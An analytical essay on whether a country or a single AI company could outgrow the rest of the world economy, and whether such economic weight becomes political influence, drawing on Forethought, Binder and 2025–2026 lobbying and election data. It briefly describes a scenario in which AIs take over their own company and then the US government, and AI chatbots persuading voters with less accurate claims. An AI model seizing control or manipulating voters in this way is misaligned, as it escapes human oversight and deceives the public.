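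If size sets the pace of growth, as in Forethought's hyperbolic model, the biggest economy pulls away from the others. But in the Industrial Revolution, the last time growth sped up this much, the biggest economies fell behind. China and India together produced half of the world's output until the early 19th century, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Share of the World’s GDP, 1CE*. Britain, which produced about a twentieth, industrialised first. So in the precedent most often used to support the argument, having the new technology early mattered much more than being big.

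Which economy is the biggest also depends on the measure. The United States is the biggest at market exchange rates, but China is if the same goods are valued at the same price everywhere, with about 20% of world output against about 15% for the United States. Market rates are a better guide to what a country can buy abroad, while valuing goods at common prices is probably a better guide to how much it can build at home.

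### Getting past half

If Britain and the United States trade freely, each can use the other's machines and inventions, so the two grow like one larger economy. The rest of the world could also trade freely without the leader, so Forethought concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

Davidson doubts that the United States could reach a majority of world output by striking a good bargain with each country in turn. A country whose share would shrink if it stopped trading can't credibly threaten to stop, and the United States hasn't traded its way to a majority in the past century. Once the leader produces more than half of world output, its threat to stop trading becomes credible, and it can hold out for deals that keep its share rising.

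Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. He cites Britain, whose share rose eightfold, from 1% to 8%. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's. If that ratio also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 73% of world output. The same increase would take China from 1:4 to 8:4, or two thirds of world output.

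But Britain's rise lasted from 1500 to 1900, and much of it came before the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison put Britain's share of world output at 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9% in 1870. Between 1700 and 1870, the ratio of British output to everyone else's rose about 3.3-fold. The same increase in that ratio would give the United States 52% of world output, just over the threshold. The increase from 1820 to 1870 would give it only 38%.

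Even these figures are rough. Broadberry warns in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's estimates for years before 1870 contain a lot of "guesstimation". The size of Britain's rise depends heavily on its starting share. If that share was really 1.5% in 1500, the rise was about fivefold.

The West as a whole is a better comparison, because it started with about the same share of world output as the United States has now. Maddison's figures, as reported by the news site Silicon Canals, show that Western Europe and what he called its offshoots (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) produced 25.5% of world output in 1820 and 55.2% in 1913. The group went from a quarter of the world economy to more than half by growing about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than everyone else for 93 years.

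The West's share of world output didn't go on to reach 99%. Growth in the richest countries settled at a steady rate, which gives the biggest economy no extra advantage, and Japan, the Soviet Union and later China industrialised too. The West was also never a single actor, and its members went to war with one another in 1914.

A bloc of countries could produce more than half of world output today without any growth. By Forethought's figures, the United States (25%), the European Union (15%), Japan (4%), Britain (3%), Canada (2%) and Australia (1.5%) add up to 50.5%. Without Australia, the total falls to 49%. If goods are valued at the same prices in every country, the whole bloc produces only somewhat over a third of world output.

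### The cost of going it alone

No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on many suppliers, including ASML for machines and TSMC for its factories in Taiwan. A leader that stopped trading would have to rediscover what those companies know before it could make more chips.

Forethought imagines that a sudden break in trade cuts output threefold everywhere. A leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. Recovering from a threefold drop takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 37 years at 3% growth but only 19 months if output doubles every year. Davidson thinks a government might well accept such a short setback in exchange for lasting dominance. It could do better still by using the threat of a break to get favourable terms, or by withdrawing from trade gradually so that its output never falls.

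The assumption that a break damages both sides equally may not hold. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output, and a break cuts its output to a third but everyone else's only to half. Both sides would then produce the same amount, and the leader would lose its majority. Whether the break hurts the leader more depends on who makes the things that are hardest to replace. If the leader's AI is among them, the others could suffer more. Several key chip suppliers are outside the United States, so a gradual withdrawal looks much more plausible than a sudden one.

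### Who would stop the technology from spreading?

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. He and Kokotajlo disagreed about how fast followers can copy, but the effort needed to stop them is a separate problem, because it falls on a government whose own companies want to sell the technology.

When an American company sells a robot to a German one, it gets paid for the robot but not for what German engineers learn from it. According to Forethought, a government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to block many such sales, or charge foreign buyers for what they learn as well as for the robot. That would take a lot of coordination. It would also exclude friendly democracies and make Americans poorer in the short run, which many of them would oppose.

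American policy so far has both restricted and promoted AI exports. The government restricts sales of AI chips to China, and in 2026 it briefly put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. Yet the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, describes a strategy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Exports may well make other countries depend on American AI, but by Davidson's argument they also help those countries grow, so exporting is a poor way to outgrow them.

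He describes two kinds of government that might make the effort. One is a small group that has seized power in the leading country and uses obedient AI to run the state and much of the economy. The other is a bloc of allies that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries and extends today's chip controls to advanced AI. Only the bloc is a case of peaceful growth, because the small group takes power in a coup.

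Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for a similar bloc, an alliance of democracies that keeps a healthy lead over its adversaries. It says growth could reach tens of percent a year, and that within a decade the leaders' output would "trounce those behind". The arithmetic supports this if the followers keep growing slowly. A country that starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 33% a year for ten years, while everyone else grows by 3%, ends up with 81%. If everyone else also starts growing by 33% after two years, it ends up with only 36%.

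The closest thing to such a bloc is Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. The Council of Economic Advisers says the partnership's members grew by 2.5% a year on average between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.1% for the G7 group of rich democracies. This difference is weak evidence about AI, because Japan belongs to both groups and the partnership is too new to have caused growth dating back to 2022.

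Authoritarian governments may find it easier to coordinate. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast from January 2026, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether such governments could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the industrial race that follows. China is the obvious candidate. Aschenbrenner notes that in ten years it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

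Poorer countries might also gain less from the spread of technology than they used to. On Forethought's *ForeCast*, the economist Phil Trammell discussed why catch-up growth in poor countries could end after full automation. Investors now build factories in poorer countries partly because workers there cost less. If robots do the work and cost the same everywhere, that reason disappears, and people in a poor country could know how to build the factories but lack the money.

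In the discussion under his essay, Davidson raised a further doubt about whether a single country could outgrow the rest of the world. If no AI company outgrows the world because it has to share its gains with its trading partners, he saw no clear reason why those partners would all be American. ASML and TSMC have at least as much to offer as most American manufacturers. The winners would all be in one country only if its government deliberately kept foreign companies out.

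### If 51 can leave 49 behind

Outgrowing the world would also set a precedent. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of output, 51 of whom form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson replies that some people will take the risk, just as coup leaders do, and that AI might help the members make promises they can't break. He finds two other replies especially convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together, and a single country's government can stop half of its economy from leaving.

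The last reply works for a country but not for a bloc. The United States has 25 points of the allies' 50.5% share of world output, and together with Australia it would have more than half of the bloc's output. America's allies would have to trust that it won't later do to them what they helped it do to others, and they would have less bargaining power by then. Before helping, they might reasonably ask for something in return, such as factories on their own soil or a share in the leading AI companies, either of which would also help technology spread within the bloc.

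### How fast would the leader have to grow?

All of this assumes that AI greatly speeds up economic growth. The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause another "Great Divergence", historians' name for the way industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Most of the estimates in its report are far too small for that. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by about 1% over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects a 7% rise worldwide, and the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers expects between 1% and 15%. The highest of the ten-year estimates, by Aldasoro and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements, is 20% to 45% for the United States.

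Even if the United States got the whole gain and nobody else got anything, its share would hardly move.

| Estimate | Gain in output after ten years | US share of world output, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9% to 1.6% | 25.2% to 25.3% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 1% to 15% | 25.2% to 27.7% |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 26.3% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20% to 45% | 28.6% to 32.6% |

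*The last column assumes that no other country gains from AI.*

The Council says that AI investment was already adding 1.3% a year to American output in early 2025, which "seemingly" rules out the lowest estimates. But this confuses spending on AI with the gains from using it. Building data centres raises a country's output during construction, whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive.

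However, every estimate in the table assumes that AI replaces only part of human labour, and the Council leaves human-level AI outside its analysis. For that case it cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which output grows by 45% a year. If the United States grew that fast and everyone else grew by 3%, it would have half of world output in a little over three years. So the modest forecasts don't really contradict Davidson's argument, because they describe a world in which AI never does all the work. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats AI doing all the work as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that deserves attention because it would be so bad.

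Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that economists who predict small effects have mostly denied the premise of AGI. Acemoglu, he says, essentially assumes that AI will stay at its 2023 level for a decade. Binder's own estimate uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He assumes that robots replace all human labour but that production methods stay as they were in 2017. He then calculates how fast these industries together could double in size if they reinvested their output.

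He estimates that with robot labour, physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of its output, since many more factories would be of little use without people to work in them. Robots remove that limit. A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour pays for itself in six weeks. Even if the economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months.

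If output doubles every year, a country with a quarter of world output needs a lead of about 19 months to match everyone else combined. A two-year lead, which is long by the standards of today's AI models, would give it 57% of world output.

The early years would also be slower, because the robots and the machines that make them don't exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two years to double again. During those first four years, a two-year lead amounts to less than one doubling. The leader gets the full benefit only if it is still two years ahead when the fast growth starts.

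### Sunlight that nobody owns

Forethought's essay describes a second route to dominance, in which a country claims resources that nobody owns yet. It mentions the high seas and patents, but the largest gains would come from space. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could in principle produce a billion times as much, if it didn't run out of raw materials.

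This doesn't automatically favour the leader. If every country claims sunlight in proportion to its economy, a country with 60% of world output gets 60% of the sunlight, so its share stays the same. To increase its share, the leader would need some advantage that lets the biggest claimant take nearly everything. Davidson thinks that is plausible but leaves the question open. Other countries would have strong reason to stop the leader if they saw this coming.

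Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Followers normally catch up once the leader's growth slows, but they can't if the leader has already taken the resources they need. Suppose two otherwise equal countries each double their solar collectors in space every year, and one started a year earlier. Once all the sunlight is claimed, the leader has two thirds of it and keeps that share. With monthly doublings and a six-month lead, it would have more than 98%.

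A billionfold increase takes 30 doublings, so at one doubling a year the contest would last about three decades. The leader would have to stay ahead throughout, while followers could watch and copy it. This route therefore suits a leader whose economy doubles in weeks, or one that can get its claims recognised early.

Getting other countries to recognize a claim in space would be a problem. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate any part of outer space, whether by declaring sovereignty or by using or occupying it. American law has let companies own the resources they extract there since 2015, but no court has decided whether a vast swarm of solar collectors would count as occupation. The nearest precedent is the growth of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which together went from 1.9% of world output in 1820 to 21.7% in 1913. They grew partly by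 settling land that they treated as unclaimed, without the agreement of the people who lived there, and the process wasn't peaceful.

### One company, nine months

A company would start with a tiny share of world output and no government of its own. Forethought still finds it "surprisingly plausible", though unlikely, that one could outgrow the rest of the world. A company is better than a country at acting as a single unit, and it can simply refuse to make sales that would help others catch up.

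A single company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research, pulling ahead for a while, and then using its better models to attract investment and buy most of the world's computing power. It would also have to fend off antitrust cases and persuade the government not to intervene. By then AI would do far more mental work than people, so the company would control nearly all of the world's useful mental labour. No company has such a monopoly at the end of 2026, when several sell models of similar quality.

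Mental labour alone doesn't produce houses or food. To produce more than everyone else combined, the company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, and it would have to get it before a rival caught up in AI. It can't buy that much. Even $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, would buy only 0.25% of the world's $400 trillion stock each year. The company would instead have to build robots and factories that build more robots and factories.

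Davidson's calculation generously gives the company $1 trillion of such equipment and nine months before its monopoly ends. If the equipment doubles every month, it grows to

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

which is more than everyone else has. Nearly everything depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | From $1 trillion to $400 trillion | From $250 billion to $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
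| 1 year | 8.6 years | 10.6 years |
| 3 months | 2.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 month | 8.6 months | 10.6 months |
| 1 week | 2 months | 2.5 months |

*Assumes that everyone else's capital stays at $400 trillion.*

Dividing the starting amount by four adds only two doublings. But if doubling takes a year instead of a month, $1 trillion grows to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. Davidson, like Binder, estimates that doubling would take about a year just after human-level AI, so he originally thought the company probably wouldn't outgrow the rest of the world.

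Some of the other figures could also be different. Forethought gets a capital stock of $400 trillion by multiplying a world output of $100 trillion by four. At the $120 trillion that Fortune uses, the stock would be $480 trillion, which the company would pass with three days to spare. But a company with far better AI could get more out of each machine. If its capital were four times as productive as everyone else's, $100 trillion would be enough, and it could get there in two fewer doublings.

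The starting trillion dollars may be the least realistic part. Anthropic has committed to spending nearly $900 billion, but over several years and mostly on computing power that others own. The company would need machine tools, robots, mines and power plants, because data centres can't build more data centres. Binder expects investors everywhere to bid for the same equipment, so prices would rise at first.

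Kokotajlo suggested that a company could sell software, drugs, films and other products that its AI could design cheaply, and spend the money on raw materials and human labour for its robot economy. Once that economy was bigger than everyone else's, the company would no longer need the money.

### Why Davidson came to take it more seriously

A reader asked why the calculation used the doubling time just after human-level AI, even though the company's AI would keep improving. Davidson replied that he had been thinking about learning by doing. If the rest of the world gets human-level AI while still having more factories than the company, it will make more robots in its next doubling than the company has ever made. It will learn more from making them, so its robots will improve faster and the company will never catch up.

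On reflection, he decided that this starts the comparison too early. Rivals with merely human-level AI are still at a great disadvantage if the company's AI is far smarter and can learn much more from each robot. The company has until its software stops improving quickly, because rivals can then reach about the same level. By then it will have had more time to experiment and much better AI for designing robots that can copy themselves quickly. It will also have gone through several generations of robots, while a rival that builds the same number all at once can't use the lessons from one generation in the next.

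Davidson added a note to the essay saying that he now found the scenario more plausible, though he still bet against the company. After trying a simple model, he thought the most likely version had a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double in number in about a month when the software explosion ends, then faster and faster. This is demanding, because getting from $250 billion to $400 trillion in six months would require each doubling to take about 13% less time than the one before.

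Kokotajlo was more optimistic about speed. He gave a chance between 5% and 50% that superintelligent AI could design and build self-copying nanomachines in under three months, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. These estimates are hard to check, whereas Binder's calculation starts from real factories. His calculation doesn't support monthly doubling, which requires assuming technology that nobody has designed.

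Such cheap machines would also make the comparison in dollars less meaningful. Binder measures physical output because the price of goods would collapse when machines make almost everything. A company might own $512 trillion of equipment at today's prices, but so many new robots would make all equipment, including its own, worth much less. The company could make most of the world's steel and robots and still earn less than half of the world's income if people spent most of their money on land and human services.

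### Could ASML hold out for a share?

The company would go faster if it could use the skills and machines of existing manufacturers, but they might not cooperate unless they got a large share of the gains. In Davidson's example, a leading AI company's models and ASML's know-how together produce a much better chipmaking machine. ASML might have a strong bargaining position over the profit, because it could wait six months and make the same deal with the company in second place.

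The nine-month calculation shows how strong. Reaching $400 trillion takes 8.6 months, so the company can afford a delay of only about eleven days. It also can't give much away. Whatever it gives to suppliers adds to the rest of the world's total, so if it builds K and everyone else has R, the largest fraction it can hand over and still own more than half is

(K − R) / 2K.

With K at $512 trillion and R at $400 trillion, the company could give away 11% of K, divided among all its suppliers, landowners and tax authorities. After one more month, it could give away 30%. The share always stays below half, however long the company continues.

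Kokotajlo thought the company would find a way around ASML. It could buy ASML, hack it and steal its data, or bribe its employees to switch sides. It could also offer ASML's suppliers huge sums to supply the company instead, and then build its own machines in less than six months. He thought ASML was close to the hardest case, because robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing have many more sellers, who would find it hard to hold out together.

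Davidson agreed that ASML was one of the hardest cases but thought many other firms in the chip industry had monopolies nearly as strong as TSMC's. He doubted that hacking would work, because these firms already guard against it. Going directly to ASML's suppliers would also take many months, since ASML's factories contain years of those suppliers' output. Meanwhile, the AI company in second place could team up with ASML and partly catch up.

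Hacking and bribery aren't peaceful growth, so Kokotajlo's remaining options are outbidding ASML for its suppliers and buying ASML itself. The suppliers have contracts with ASML and would take time to deliver. Buying ASML would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the Dutch government, which already controls exports of ASML's advanced machines, can block takeovers of companies with sensitive technology.

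ASML's bargaining position is strong only while it can expect a second buyer. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence for years, for instance by sabotage, in which case ASML would gain nothing by waiting for another buyer. A company that ruled out sabotage would have to stay years ahead through research and investment, while ASML and every other supplier had good reason to help its rivals.

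## Does economic weight turn into political influence?

The Dutch government can block a takeover of ASML, and a leading AI company's own government can do far more. It can tax the company, break it up, take it over or forbid it to sell its models. A company that hopes to outgrow the world therefore needs years of favorable political decisions. Its wealth might help it get them, or might lead a government to intervene against it.

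### Who takes over whom?

In KatjaGrace's reading group, Christiano thought a dominant firm was more likely to lose its assets than to take other people's. Kokotajlo imagined a company taking over the US government through politics. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he bases this on the claim that small groups often gain control of large ones. He usually pictured a company that its own AIs had already taken over, so his scenario depends more on the AIs' political skill than on the company's money.

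The two views are closer than they look. In the 2019 discussion, Kokotajlo doubted that a company could take over the world just by selling very good products, because it would attract too much attention and end up nationalised, taxed or copied. He thought the company would therefore need the government on its side. The remaining dispute is whether a company would gain enough influence to prevent intervention before it alarmed people into intervening.

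A company could gain political influence by paying for lobbying and election campaigns, supplying something the government can't easily replace, shaping what people read and believe, or bargaining with foreign governments that want its models. American politics in 2025 and 2026 offers some evidence on each.

### Lobbying is cheap

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The older technology companies still spend the most. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports that Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and Alphabet $5.3 million. Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. These are tiny amounts for such companies; Anthropic's spending was less than 0.02%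 of its revenue that quarter.

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* argues that the big spenders got the policies they wanted, including federal support for data centres and an end to the ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. The chipmaker Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as the year before. It had taken a $4.5 billion charge that spring, when Washington restricted the chips it had designed for China. If the lobbying changed the policy, it cost very little compared with that loss. But the spending may not explain the change, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also made his case to President Trump in person. The government also demanded a quarter of the revenue from the chips it then allowed, which reduced Nvidia's gain.

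Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) similarly argues that the industry's gifts to Trump's incoming administration brought clear "returns" in influence over policy. The timing fits that claim, but an administration that already favoured light regulation might have done much the same without the gifts.

### The November elections

Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates, and to groups that don't name their donors. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress by early November.

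The money came from opposing camps. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorts it by who gave it and how their candidates fared.

| Group | Main donors | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | Light regulation, with one national law overriding state laws | Lost a Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won a House race in Florida and safe seats |
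| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million) | Binding safety rules | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The most Leading the Future spent on a close race was $4.8 million, to support the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

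The candidates' party explains the results better than the idea that industry money lost and safety money won. Gage names 13 candidates whom the first two networks backed. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, who won, and Public First backed the Republican. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. That applies to the third group too, because it opposed nine Republicans and only one Democrat.

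Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. An exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both can be true, because someone who dislikes data centres may have planned to vote Democratic anyway. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published had pro-AI records. This is little evidence that those records hurt them unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had such records too.

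The ballot measures are better evidence because they had no party label. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of the 41 measures, so the industry's money had not made data centres popular.

Win rates can also overstate the industry's influence. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, much as Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, does. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million had been spent backing losing candidates.

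But a super PAC can gain influence without winning if politicians fear it will spend against them. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less after November, and predicts a strong AI safety law in early 2027, if Trump will sign it. Donors seem to have lost confidence in Leading the Future, which reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

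The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on issues few voters follow, and often loses once they pay attention. Voters are more likely to follow plans for a data centre next door than chip export rules. If Culpepper is right, a company on its way to producing half of the world's output would find it harder to get its way, because voters would notice its growth.

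### Laws with small fines

Companies have had more success shaping laws than stopping them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour limit for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

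In 2024, California's governor vetoed an AI bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. Anthropic endorsed the bill's milder successor, SB 53, while OpenAI asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Its maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter pace.

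The industry's larger goal is a national law that overrides state AI laws, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). It doesn't have one, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House later pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against the industry's money and won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

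Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposite sides of this argument. A single leading company can buy less political influence than the AI industry as a whole, because its rivals have money too.

### The Pentagon and its supplier

A government that depends on one company's AI might have to accept the company's terms. Anthropic tested this when it asked for assurances that the American military wouldn't use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions. Officials threatened to make Anthropic comply by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry. In early 2026 the Pentagon instead designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems.

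The courts have disagreed about it. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

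This partly supports Christiano's view. The government overrode one of the world's leading AI companies on a matter the company cared about deeply, and did so because the company could have had leverage over the government. The Pentagon also had an alternative, since OpenAI agreed to supply it within a day of the talks breaking down.

But the government took none of Anthropic's assets, and the company's revenue grew about sevenfold between January and August. If a company had no serious competitor, the Pentagon would find it much harder to stop doing business with that company, and would have much more reason to use the Defense Production Act.

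### What people read and believe

So far the industry has mostly tried to influence voters with ordinary advertising. Bellingcat, a group of investigative researchers, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). One praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement, and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Researchers told Arizona Capitol Times (2026) that most of the industry's ads don't mention AI. Such ads might elect a friendly politician, but they are unlikely to change voters' minds about AI.

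A chatbot might turn economic weight into political influence. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans discuss the 2024 election with a chatbot. When it argued for Kamala Harris, it moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical campaign ads. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

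This evidence favours Kokotajlo most, because the tool gets better as AI does. But the people in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics, and a company that slanted its product would risk exposure. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change. A subtle slant on something like AI regulation would be harder to spot, and if only one company were left, users couldn't compare its answers with a competitor's.

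### Foreign governments that need access

A leading company may have more power over other countries than over its own. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told 80,000 Hours that a group of middle-sized powers would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive frontier model. For most of them, buying access is the only realistic choice. He suggests that they build data centres for AI companies and, in return, ask to get new models on the same terms as American customers.

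The companies can be difficult partners. OpenAI pulled back from a planned data-centre project in Britain, citing copyright rules and energy prices, two matters that British politicians decide. Leicht thinks such deals could also give the companies a reason to lobby Washington on behalf of the host countries.

The interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted that this would help much when it mattered. He cited a Wired report that the US government had restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 partly because the company gave a South Korean telecoms firm access to Mythos. Leicht replied that the restriction had cut off American customers too, so it hadn't put foreign customers at a disadvantage. That may reassure foreign customers, but the restriction still shows how little say the company had. An American company can bargain hard with the British or South Korean government only while the US government allows it to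 sell in those countries.

### The company that ruled Bengal

The East India Company is the most extreme case of a business that acquired political power. It began in 1600 with a royal charter and a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1765, after the company's army had won control of Bengal, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes there and in two neighbouring provinces. Around 20 million people lived in the three provinces. Robert Clive, the company's governor, expected a yearly surplus of about £1.65 million.

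From 1767 the British state made the East India Company pay it £400,000 a year. By 1772 famine, war and mismanagement had brought the company close to bankruptcy, and Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year in exchange for some control over how it governed. A government board began supervising the company's Indian policy in 1784. The company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and had to stop trading altogether in 1833. After the rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territory and its army.

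In this case, a small group did gain control of a much larger one, as Kokotajlo says, and a state did eventually seize what the group had gained, as Christiano would expect. But the state took 93 years to complete the seizure, and the company took control of a distant country rather than winning over its own. Because the company used force, its rise is weak evidence about peaceful growth.

### Standard Oil's bad investment

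Standard Oil grew mostly through business, some of it ruthless. John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded it in Ohio in 1870, and within about ten years it controlled around 90% of American oil refining.

Standard Oil also tried to buy political influence. It gave $250,000 to William McKinley's presidential campaign in 1896, and its executives gave about $100,000 to Theodore Roosevelt's in 1904. Two years later, Roosevelt's government sued the company under the antitrust law of 1890. In 1907, after scandals over such donations, Congress banned corporations from donating to federal campaigns. In May 1911, the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, which became 34 separate companies.

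The court broke up Standard Oil only some thirty years after the company first dominated the industry, when competitors had already cut its share of refining to about 65%. The break-up ended one organisation's control of the industry but left its owners' wealth intact. Rockefeller kept his shares in the new companies, and by common estimates his fortune tripled within two years.

### Can governments act in time?

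Antitrust cases can still take much longer than the nine months the leading company has in Forethought's scenario. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge decided on remedies in September 2025, without breaking the company up.

Ordinary taxes wouldn't stop it either. Suppose a company doubles in size every year by reinvesting all its profits. Taxing those profits at 21%, the US corporate rate, would only slow the doubling to every 15 months. To hold growth to 3% a year, the government would have to take about 96%. American law also lets companies deduct most equipment purchases from their taxable profits at once, so a company that spends all its profits on new machines might owe almost nothing.

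Emergency powers are much faster. The US government restricted Fable 5 within days of its release. It can also become a part-owner of a company quickly, as it did in August 2025 when it converted subsidies for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10%. So a government has the power to stop a company, and the company can't hide its data centres and factories. The company needs officials who don't want to use that power, because they rely on its taxes and technology, fear falling behind another country, or believe what it tells them.

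### How to measure conversion

Wealth could turn into influence in proportion, faster or slower, or it could provoke so much resistance that influence falls. To tell which, one has to compare how fast the two change. One way is to list the political decisions on which a company has taken a clear position and count the share w that go its way. Since w can't exceed 100%, the odds, w/(1 − w), are a better measure of influence than w itself. The rate of conversion is then

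ε = ln(odds now / odds before) / ln(revenue now / revenue before).

Suppose a company's revenue grows ninefold. If its win rate rises from 50% to 90%, its odds of winning also rise ninefold, so ε is 1 and its influence has grown as fast as its revenue. If its win rate rises only to 75%, ε is 0.5. If the rate falls to 25%, ε is −0.5, meaning that growth has reduced the company's influence.

Spending is easier to count but measures only what a company puts in. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million a year later, a 4.3-fold increase, while OpenAI's rose 1.8-fold. During 2025, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about ninefold and OpenAI's about fourfold. On this measure, ε is about 0.7 for Anthropic and 0.4 for OpenAI. Both companies could easily have spent more. Anthropic's entire $40 million for Public First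 equals about five hours of its revenue at the third quarter's rate.

Counting wins is harder, because researchers have to know what would have happened anyway. For elections, they could compare candidates who got AI money with similar candidates who didn't. If Republicans in comparable districts lost eight points and those with AI money lost seven, the money gained them about one point. For laws, they could compare the first draft with the final text, as with the fines in New York. They would also have to give big decisions more weight and account for companies choosing causes that are already popular. Anthropic asks for AI regulation, which many voters want, so it would probably win some of its fights without spending anything.

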